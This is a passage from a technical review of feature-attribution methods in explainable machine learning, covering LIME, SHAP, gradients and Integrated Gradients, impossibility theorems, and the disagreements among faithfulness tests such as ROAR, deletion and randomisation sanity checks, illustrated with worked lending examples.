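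Garreau and von Luxburg observed that all the coefficients fall to zero as the kernel narrows. More perturbations would fix this in principle, but seldom in practice. *Explaining the Explainer* attributes the effect to the bins. If only perturbations that share every bin with the explained input have any weight, the surrogate can fit only a constant. With unlimited perturbations, though, the few that differ in one bin would still reveal that column's effect, however small their weights. The later paper's formula for linear models confirms this, since its coefficients don't depend on the kernel width.

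The zeros come from the penalty on coefficient size that GLIME was designed to avoid. For a table with two columns, four bins per column and a kernel width of 0.2, the penalty would shrink a coefficient to less than 1 per cent of its proper size at the default 5,000 perturbations. Recovering half the proper size would take about 1.4 million perturbations, or more than $10^{22}$ at a width of 0.1. Removing the penalty or sampling closer to the input takes far less computation.

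Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, which keeps the coefficients away from zero and lets them stabilize quickly. But Laugel and colleagues found that a wide kernel also lets global features dominate. With the default sampler, an analyst therefore has to choose between a stable answer about a broad region and a noisy one about a small region.

Fixing the other faults that the evidence shows would take a different sampler, different bins, different weights or a nonlinear surrogate, rather than a larger sample. More perturbations would not straighten the decision boundary in Burger's half-moons example, make two applicants in the same bracket distinguishable, or stop a coefficient's sign from depending on the kernel width. The added perturbations would also be no more realistic, because LIME would generate them in the same way.

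An analyst can tell which problem an explanation has by running LIME with 5,000 perturbations and again with 20,000, then comparing both surrogates' predictions with the model's on fresh inputs close to the one being explained. If the coefficients change a lot between the two runs, noise is still a problem. If they barely change and the error near the input is still large, the surrogate has converged on a poor description of the model there.

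## Whether Shapley values and gradients describe local behaviour better

Shapley values and gradients don't, in general, describe a model better than LIME near the explained input, so LIME's poor fit there is not a good reason to switch to them. A gradient is exact for tiny changes but can be badly wrong for larger ones. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can have the wrong sign even for tiny changes.

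### Eight ways to fit a straight line

The alternatives have more in common with LIME than their origins suggest. Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all solve versions of one problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\,\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x_0$ is the input being explained, and $\xi$ is a random change to $x_0$, drawn from a distribution $Z$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the surrogate $g$ is from the model at the changed input. All eight methods use linear surrogates and differ only in the random changes and the loss.

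LIME's loss compares outputs. The gradient methods use a loss that compares slopes:

$$\ell = \left\lVert \nabla f - \nabla g \right\rVert^2$$

A linear surrogate has the same slopes everywhere, so at best it matches the model's average slopes. SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the input. Both methods therefore also fit a surrogate, without running a regression.

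The table gives the neighbourhood and loss for each method. In this analysis the baseline is zero, so switching a feature off means setting it to zero.

| Method | Random changes to the input | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous features | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
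| Gradient times input | All features scaled by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, weighted by LIME's kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Changes in output |

The neighbourhoods used by Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP reach the baseline, so they can extend too far from the input to be called local. DeepLIFT doesn't fit the scheme, because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

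Han and colleagues checked the theory on life-expectancy and credit data, explaining 100 inputs for each model. LIME's explanations resembled those of KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. On these data, the methods therefore differed mainly by whether they replace features with a baseline or change them slightly, rather than by whether they use a surrogate.

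### No best explanation for every neighbourhood

If each method fits a line to a different neighbourhood, none can be best for all of them. Han and colleagues call their version of this a no-free-lunch theorem. It uses the distance between the model and the whole family of surrogates, which is the worst error of the best surrogate:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is over one neighbourhood of the input, its largest error over some other neighbourhood of the same input is at least $d(f, G)$. To prove this, take the point where the explanation's error is largest, and let the second neighbourhood be the line segment from the explained input to that point. The largest error on the segment is then the explanation's largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best surrogate.

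The table shows the trade-off in the AND example by giving the size of each explanation's error when both features are on, when only one is on, and when neither is. The gradient is that of $x_1 x_2$, a smooth version of AND.

| Explanation of AND | Both on | One on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, halving weights | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
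| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any linear explanation of AND is off by at least 0.25 on some input. The gradient predicts the effect of switching off one feature exactly, but it has the largest error of the four explanations when both are switched off. The reverse is true of SHAP. The gradient is therefore better for finding the effect of losing one feature, and SHAP is better for comparing the input with the baseline.

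The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may extend to the far end of the input space. An explanation that fits well near the input may therefore still be reliable in that region. The practical lesson is to choose the neighbourhood before the method. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they recommend that analysts report the baseline and perturbation distribution with the result.

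Comparisons between methods also depend on how the features are changed. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network by changing the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

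### Recovering a model that is already linear

Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard called model recovery. If the black-box model belongs to the same family as the surrogate, a perfect explanation exists, and the method should be able to find it.

Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x$ and the input is 10. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 3, which is the model's coefficient. The other five methods return 30, the coefficient times the input, so they fail the test on continuous data. This failure is mild, because anyone who knows the baseline is zero can divide 30 by 10 to recover the coefficient, and Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss has the same effect.

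On/off methods have a more serious problem with models whose output rises and falls. If $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and the input is 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion would all assign the feature zero effect, although the slope at that point is about −3.14.

For features that really are on or off, gradients have no meaning, and only LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass. None of the eight methods passes for features that take several separate values, such as number of children, and Han and colleagues advise designing a new method for them. Real tables often mix all three kinds of feature, so the criterion doesn't identify a single best method for tabular data.

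### A positive attribution and a falling output

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can be no better than random guessing at revealing how the model behaves near the input. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

One feature is enough to see the problem. Take the model

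$$f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of +1. But the slope at $x = 1$ is −1. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, and lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises it to 1.08. The simpler model $f(x) = x$ also gets +1 at the same input, and there raising $x$ does raise the output. A user who sees only the +1 can't tell which model it came from.

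The proof extends this idea to many features. Take any model and add an extra term $h$ that depends only on feature $j$. Let $h$ be zero everywhere near the explained input and $-c$ at the baseline. The new model behaves exactly like the old one near the input. What happens to the attribution follows from the axioms. As Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a complete method that gives ignored features zero has no freedom over a term with only one feature. It must give feature $j$ the whole difference:

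$$h(x_j) - h(x'_j) = 0 - (-c) = c$$

By linearity, feature $j$'s attribution in the combined model rises by $c$. This $c$ can be any number, so every local behaviour is compatible with every attribution.

Now suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the attribution whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. For any attribution, there is a rising model and a falling model that both produce it. If the rule answers "raise" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second. In the worst case, therefore,

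$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising a rising model and specificity the chance of recognising a falling one. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already adds up to 1.

The argument assumes that the baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the region the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the extra term. If the user knows the model is linear, the second assumption fails and the attribution does reveal the slope.

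Plain gradients are not complete, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. In the example, the gradient correctly gives −1, but it can't be relied on to predict the effect of a large change. Extending the slope at $x = 1$ back to $x = 0$ predicts an output of 2, when the real output is 0.

### When curvature is limited

Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe the impossibility result as one that holds when the assumptions are "too general". Their own theorem suggests when complete attributions should be more useful. For a smooth model, any attribution that is complete, linear and zero for ignored features equals

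$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The first term is the slope times the distance from the baseline. The remainder comes from the model's curvature, and for methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, its size is at most a constant times the number of features times the greatest curvature. It vanishes for a linear model. In the example, the first term is −1 and the remainder is +2, so curvature reverses the sign.

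This is somewhat reassuring for a nearly linear model with a few features, but much less so when the input is a photograph, because the upper bound on the remainder grows with the number of pixels.

Choosing a closer baseline to reduce the effect of curvature still doesn't make Shapley values give the slope. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws the values of absent features from inputs near the explained one instead of the whole population. If the reference values are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, the average output of $3x - 2x^2$ is about 0.993, so the attribution at $x = 1$ is +0.007, although the slope there is −1. The slope's effects on either side of the input cancel, leaving only the effect of the curve. Neighbourhood SHAP compares a person with similar people, which may be useful, but an applicant couldn't use the sign of the attribution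 to decide whether to raise or lower $x$.

### AND and OR get the same Shapley values

Complete attributions can also hide what happens when a feature is removed. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have both a steady income and a guarantor, and another approves applicants who have either. Both lenders would approve an applicant who has both, but if the guarantor withdrew, only the second lender would still approve the loan.

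SHAP gives the same explanation for both decisions. Each feature's Shapley value for AND is 0.5, as before. For OR, a feature adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its average contribution is also 0.5.

| Method | Each feature's score for AND | Each feature's score for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, smooth versions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
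| LIME, halving weights | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Plain gradient, smooth versions | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |

The smooth versions are $x_1 x_2$ for AND and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ for OR, with a baseline of zero for each feature.

LIME can describe local behaviour better than SHAP here because its kernel gives more weight to perturbations close to the explained input. If each feature switched off multiplies a perturbation's weight by $r$, each feature's coefficient is $1/(1+r)$ for AND and $r/(1+r)$ for OR. As $r$ falls towards zero, these coefficients approach 1 and 0, the true effects of switching off one feature. With equal weights ($r = 1$), LIME's coefficients distinguish AND from OR no better than Shapley values do. LIME's default kernels are wide, which brings it close to that case.

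Occlusion gets both answers exactly right with one query per feature. For an OR lender, however, it gives both features 0, which could suggest that neither contributed to the approval. SHAP interaction values avoid both problems by describing AND as 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, and OR as 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair.

An attribution for ten on/off features reduces 1,024 outputs, one for each combination of features, to ten numbers, so some loss of information is inevitable. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) argues that the linearity axiom makes this loss worse than necessary. It proves that, with three or more features, an analyst can alter a function in a way that leaves its Shapley values unchanged but changes the order in which adding features raises the output fastest.

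Reporting a second set of values with different weights would distinguish AND from OR, but not every pair of models. Shapley values belong to a family called semivalues, which average a feature's contributions using weights that depend only on how many other features are present. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) covers all 7,579 voting rules for five voters in which an extra vote in favour can never defeat a motion. Some of these rules work differently but get identical values from every semivalue.

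Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point an applicant towards a change that would reverse the decision and also stay nearly the same when the input barely changes. Suppose a model approves anyone whose value is at most 1 or at least 3, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. An applicant at 1.99 has to go down to be approved, while one at 2.01 has to go up. A useful attribution must therefore switch direction between two almost identical applicants. If it changes gradually instead, it has to pass through zero, where it gives no advice.

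Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, so replacing one with another doesn't help. One solution they discuss is to return several attributions, which would let the person at 2 see both routes.

### Near chance on trained networks

One could reply that the impossibility theorem describes the worst case. Its proof adds a term designed to mislead, and nobody trains a network to contain such a term. Training might favour functions smooth enough for SHAP and Integrated Gradients to indicate local behaviour correctly most of the time.

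Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ordinary trained networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on the tasks in their study. More local methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

These results make the worst-case reply much less convincing, because the failure occurred in models that nobody had designed to cause it. They also support LIME on the narrow question of local behaviour. But LIME's advantage was limited to simple tabular data, so the results do not show that it is reliable for the complex models that most need explaining. The experiments also did not test whether SHAP divides up a prediction fairly, which is what its axioms are about.

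### Whether an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation gives a user any information about a model's other outputs beyond what the prediction alone gives.

Their definition starts with what the user already knows. Let $F$ be the set of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once the user sees the prediction at $x_0$, only the models that make that prediction remain. Call this set $F_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then narrows it to $F_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also get the same explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give on it. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

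$$\Pr_{S}\Bigl( F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S \Bigr) > 0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of outputs that was possible before. This is a weak condition, since ruling out one combination in a small region is enough. An explanation that only repeats the prediction fails it. The gradient of a model known to be linear easily passes, because the slopes and one output determine the whole model.

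If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, they can't infer anything about its outputs at nearby inputs from its gradient at $x_0$. For any finite list of other inputs, the model could have a different slope at $x_0$ and still give the same outputs on the list, because it can bend in a region too small to contain any of them. A limit on how fast the slope changes solves this problem, but a limit on how steep the model can be does not, since the slope could still change abruptly. For example, if the slope at $x_0$ is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, increasing the input by 0.1 must raise the output by at least 0.09.

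Gradients can fail even when a model is almost linear. A model can stay within 0.01 of a straight line and still have wiggles, so the gradient at a single point may be the slope of a wiggle rather than of the line. A wider neighbourhood is better here because LIME and SHAP average outputs over a region, and wiggles of at most 0.01 can barely affect those averages.

SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. With marginal averaging, the SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can put each input on a finite list into its own tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, so it can give any outputs on the list without changing its SHAP values. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and a long enough list uses them all. The tree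 then has no spare leaves for adjusting its SHAP values, so the explanation becomes informative.

Correlated features create a separate problem. Günther and colleagues prove that, for one family of models, marginal SHAP values are uninformative when two features always have the same value. Changing the model's outputs for feature combinations that never occur can produce the desired SHAP values without changing its predictions for combinations that do occur.

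The negative results for gradients and SHAP still hold when a user receives any finite number of explanations for different inputs, because a flexible enough model can match each explanation by changing its outputs in a tiny region. Anchors do no better for unlimited trees unless their precision is exactly 1, in which case the rule guarantees the prediction throughout a region.

### How much the definition demands

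The negative results depend on a strict standard, under which an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty. People usually reason with probabilities instead. Someone who has seen many trained models may reasonably expect a steep slope to continue for a short distance, even if a more unusual model remains possible. Günther and colleagues leave such reasoning for future work.

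The positive results are also easy to overstate. SHAP is technically informative about a tree of depth 20, which can have over a million leaves, but the user may learn very little from it. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They still consider uninformative explanations useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a misleading one does little harm. They worry about high-stakes uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. For example, a doctor might use a SHAP chart to predict what would happen if a patient's highest-ranked risk factor improved.

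They recommend giving recipients more than the attribution itself, such as a limit on the model's complexity or evidence that the explanation is stable around the input. This leads back towards Rudin's argument for interpretable models. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) compares the problem to clustering, the task of finding groups in data. Researchers' proofs that clustering algorithms worked relied on assumptions so strong that the groups would be obvious to anyone who looked.

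The comparison goes a little too far, because a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to follow, and a neural network with limited curvature may be just as hard to read. Explanations of such models can carry information that people couldn't get by inspecting the models. But the developer has to establish and disclose the limit on depth or curvature, which a standard SHAP chart or saliency map doesn't include.

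### Contribution and change

A better reply from SHAP's supporters is that it measures contribution relative to a baseline, not local change. In the example of $3x - 2x^2$, moving from 0 to 1 does raise the output by 1. In the AND and OR examples, both features contributed equally to raising the output from 0 to 1, so 0.5 each is a reasonable division for both lenders. The distinction is even clearer in an additive model, where SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to the average, yet Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the curves for the individual features can be arbitrarily complex.

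This reply defends the numbers but concedes that they don't describe local behaviour. SHAP therefore doesn't help someone who objects to LIME because its coefficients misstate the effect of a small change, since SHAP isn't designed to measure that effect. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation, even though it is computed from gradients. Plain gradients do measure the effect of a small change, but only for differentiable models, and the user can't tell from one gradient how far from the input that slope holds.

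### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest starting with a concrete question and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. They found that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

Someone who wants to know whether to raise $x$ in $3x - 2x^2$ can run the model at 1.1 and see the output fall. For the two lenders, removing the guarantor and rerunning the model shows which one would now refuse. With ten features, removing each one separately takes ten queries and removing every pair takes another 45, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values with a single baseline.

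Random queries can also support a claim about a whole neighbourhood. Suppose a lender wants to tell an applicant that a raise of up to £2,000 would not lead to a refusal, even if the applicant's other details changed slightly. The lender can draw 300 random inputs that fit this description. If the model approves all of them, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases. This method makes no assumption about the model's shape, and its neighbourhood and error rate are explicit. It does not prove that the model would never refuse, because the sample could have missed a rare exception.

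Direct queries share some of LIME's limitations. The analyst still has to choose realistic changes, and a rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model. Direct queries also require a specific question. A developer who opens an unfamiliar model with 200 features may not have one yet, but an attribution can suggest which features to examine first. The developer can then test those features directly before acting on the ranking.

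## Whether faithfulness can be tested without a known right answer

Claims that one attribution method is more faithful than another depend on tests, and different tests often rank different methods first. Each test measures how well an attribution fits one kind of change to the input or the model, but none measures faithfulness in general.

Surrogates are easier to score than attributions because they make predictions, which an analyst can compare with the model's on any chosen inputs, as Burger did at several distances from the explained input. An attribution such as "income 3, age 1" makes no predictions by itself, so the usual measures for comparing two functions don't apply to it, as Subhash and colleagues point out. The analyst first has to decide whether the 3 is a slope, a share of the credit or just a place in a ranking.

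The analyst also cannot compare the list of features with a known right answer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) notes that if researchers knew which features mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate which ones did. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) points out that the explanations people prefer may not describe how the system works, so their approval does not show that an explanation is faithful.

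One solution is to treat the attributions as slopes and check the changes they predict. Yeh and colleagues did this in 2019 with a measure called infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - \bigl(f(x) - f(x-I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. In the earlier example of $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 10$, the plain gradient has an infidelity of zero. Gradient times input gives 30, so if $I$ is 1, the predicted change is 30, the real change is 3, and the squared error is 729. This error arises only because infidelity treats the input's contribution of 30 as a slope.

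The choice of random changes matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey note that, for any given distribution of changes, a least-squares fit to those changes has the lowest possible infidelity. The choice of distribution therefore determines which explanation scores best.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, an analyst removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and records how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests need a substitute for the missing features.

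A linear model with two features shows how much the replacement matters. Let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with input (1, 5), so the output is 8. The plain gradient is (3, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input is (3, 5), which ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the output after the first deletion.

| What replaces a deleted feature | Plain gradient ($x_1$ deleted) | Gradient times input ($x_2$ deleted) |
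|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| The feature's average (0 for $x_1$, 4 for $x_2$) | 5 | 7 |

The output after both deletions is the same in either order, so the method with the lower output after the first deletion scores better. That is gradient times input if the features are replaced with zeros, and the plain gradient if they are replaced with averages. In general, replacing feature $i$ of a linear model with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, so an attribution that uses the same baseline as the test always ranks the features in the best order.

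Deep networks are also sensitive to the replacement. *Back to the Baseline* scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the same ResNet50 network, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with what replaced the pixels. The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 replacements because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were still very unlike the training data. This is worrying because a method could score well just by quickly making the images more like the training data.

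No existing replacement in the study both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of the replacements, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the whole image.

A test and a method can be mismatched unintentionally. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways of finding the database columns that a model relies on. Three removed columns in the same way as the test and scored similarly. The fourth shuffled the values instead and scored very differently. Its explanations may have been worse, or they may only have reflected a different kind of removal.

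### Retraining after removal

If deleting pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the cause may be lost information or that the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues designed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the two. In every training and test image, they took the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest and replaced them with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Since this network was trained on images with the same kind of alteration, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels were informative. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

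A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Much of the drop in an ordinary deletion test can therefore occur because the network was not trained on images with deleted pixels.

They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, this ranking looked good, because deleting the useless features quickly lowered accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began deleting the informative features.

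On the photographs, three well-known methods did no better than deleting pixels at random, and usually did worse: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, didn't help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares those gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random deletion.

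ROAR can also give a correct explanation a bad score, because it retrains the model. The lender's model, for example, uses home ownership and ignores home insurance, but the same applicants have both. A correct attribution ranks home ownership first. If a tester deletes that column and retrains, the new model can use insurance instead, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest deleting different numbers of features to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Here the drop would come only after both columns were deleted.

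The shape of the deleted area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds. With half of each image gone, retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent gone, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rate the rectangle far above the scattered pixels, even though neither choice depends on the model.

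Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods, a step that cannot add any information about the model. Gaussian blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such biases. Blurring may have improved the ranking of pixels by removing noise, but that can't explain the success of the rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods scattered their deletions, so some of those two methods' large advantage may have come from shape alone.

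### Randomising the model

A more modest test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) were worried that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that stays the same in both tests can't help a developer debug the model.

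When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights, plain gradients changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map based on gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the maps stayed similar if the signs of their values were ignored. A bird's outline was still visible in these unsigned maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input and so retain some of the photograph's structure.

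Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test's result depends on the task. Many benchmark images contain a single centred object. An untrained network may already respond to that object, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too, so the two networks' maps should look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks without this problem. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99 per cent accurate. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. An untrained network gave visibly different maps. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps but no scores, so their results show that guided backpropagation can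 reflect what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does so.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

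They give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that a map of pure noise would get an excellent score in a randomisation test, because it would be completely different for the randomised network, yet it would contain no information about either network. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may make them noisier still.

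The other reason is that a partly randomised network may still behave much as before. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, because connections that skip the layer carried most of the signal. A faithful explanation should then barely change, so it would score poorly on the test.

Binder and several co-authors helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation. They admit that their blurring test depends on the choice of replacement, but their argument about noise holds regardless. They accept that an explanation should respond to changes in the model, and recommend randomisation as a pass/fail check. That seems right, and it leaves the original warning about guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs largely intact.

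### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by creating a case in which they know what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text that Bastings and colleagues proposed. A researcher inserts words that give away the label into the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and checks how highly each attribution method ranks them.

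Researchers need to confirm that a model uses what they planted, because it may ignore it, as Chen and colleagues' sparse model could do with correlated genes. Hand-built networks like those in *XAI-Units* don't need this check, since their designers set the weights. Lee and colleagues argue that, without known attributions, most measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others.

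A planted word is usually a strong, simple cue, so a method that finds it may still fail on a model that combines hundreds of weak ones. Similarly, passing Han and colleagues' model-recovery test on a linear model is little evidence that a method will work on a curved one. Planting a word also establishes which features matter but not what their numbers should be. In the AND example, each feature's correct number is 0.5 or 1, depending on the definition. To grade the numbers, a researcher has to choose a definition, and the methods already differ on that choice.

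### Whether the measures agree

Two common measures score an explanation that names a set of features $R$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R})$$

To test sufficiency, the analyst keeps only the features in $R$, and a small drop in the model's output is good. To test comprehensiveness, the analyst deletes those features, and a large drop is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

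Suppose a lender's model gives 0.6 to anyone with savings or a guarantor, and adds 0.4 for a steady job. An applicant with all three scores 1. One explanation of this score names the savings and another names the job. The savings alone would give 0.6 and the job alone 0.4, so the savings explanation does better on sufficiency. Removing the savings leaves the score at 1, because the applicant still has a guarantor, while removing the job lowers it to 0.6, so the job explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, but an applicant who is thinking of leaving the job needs the comprehensiveness result.

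The proof shows that measures can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret documents, compared the rankings from different faithfulness measures. Five correlated strongly with one another and a sixth correlated moderately, but two showed no correlation with any of the others. Several of the five work in nearly the same way, by removing features and recording the output, so their agreement is limited evidence that they measure faithfulness.

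*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) brings attributions closer to surrogates by building a predictor from each explanation and testing it on new data. It ranked four explanation methods in each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.433 with those from infidelity and 0.452 with those from faithfulness correlation, a measure that replaces random groups of features with their averages. Two rankings of four methods have a correlation of 0.4 if the winner in one comes third in the other and the remaining methods keep their order. An analyst who switched measures could easily choose a different method.

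### What a tester has to state

A ranking means little until the tester specifies which inputs the test covers, what replaces a removed feature and what question the attribution should answer. Shanklin and colleagues divide these choices slightly differently, into which comparisons a test makes, which response it counts in the explanation's favour and how it combines the results. They argue that the intended use should justify each choice.

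Their example comes from US law, which requires lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. One bank has proposed choosing the reasons with the highest average Baseline Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open, and the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not settle those.

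In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items in three groups for any study that uses additive attributions, which divide a prediction among its features.

| Group | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the exact output explained<br>2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display<br>3. The baseline |
| The method | 4. How the method represents absent features or draws perturbations<br>5. The path or sampling scheme<br>6. Which axioms hold and which don't<br>7. Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds |
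| The evidence | 8. The result of a randomisation check<br>9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability<br>10. Known failure modes that may apply |

The checklist is only a proposal, but its first seven items would at least show when two sets of "SHAP values" are different quantities. Item 9 is weaker because a study can satisfy it with whichever faithfulness measure makes its method look best.

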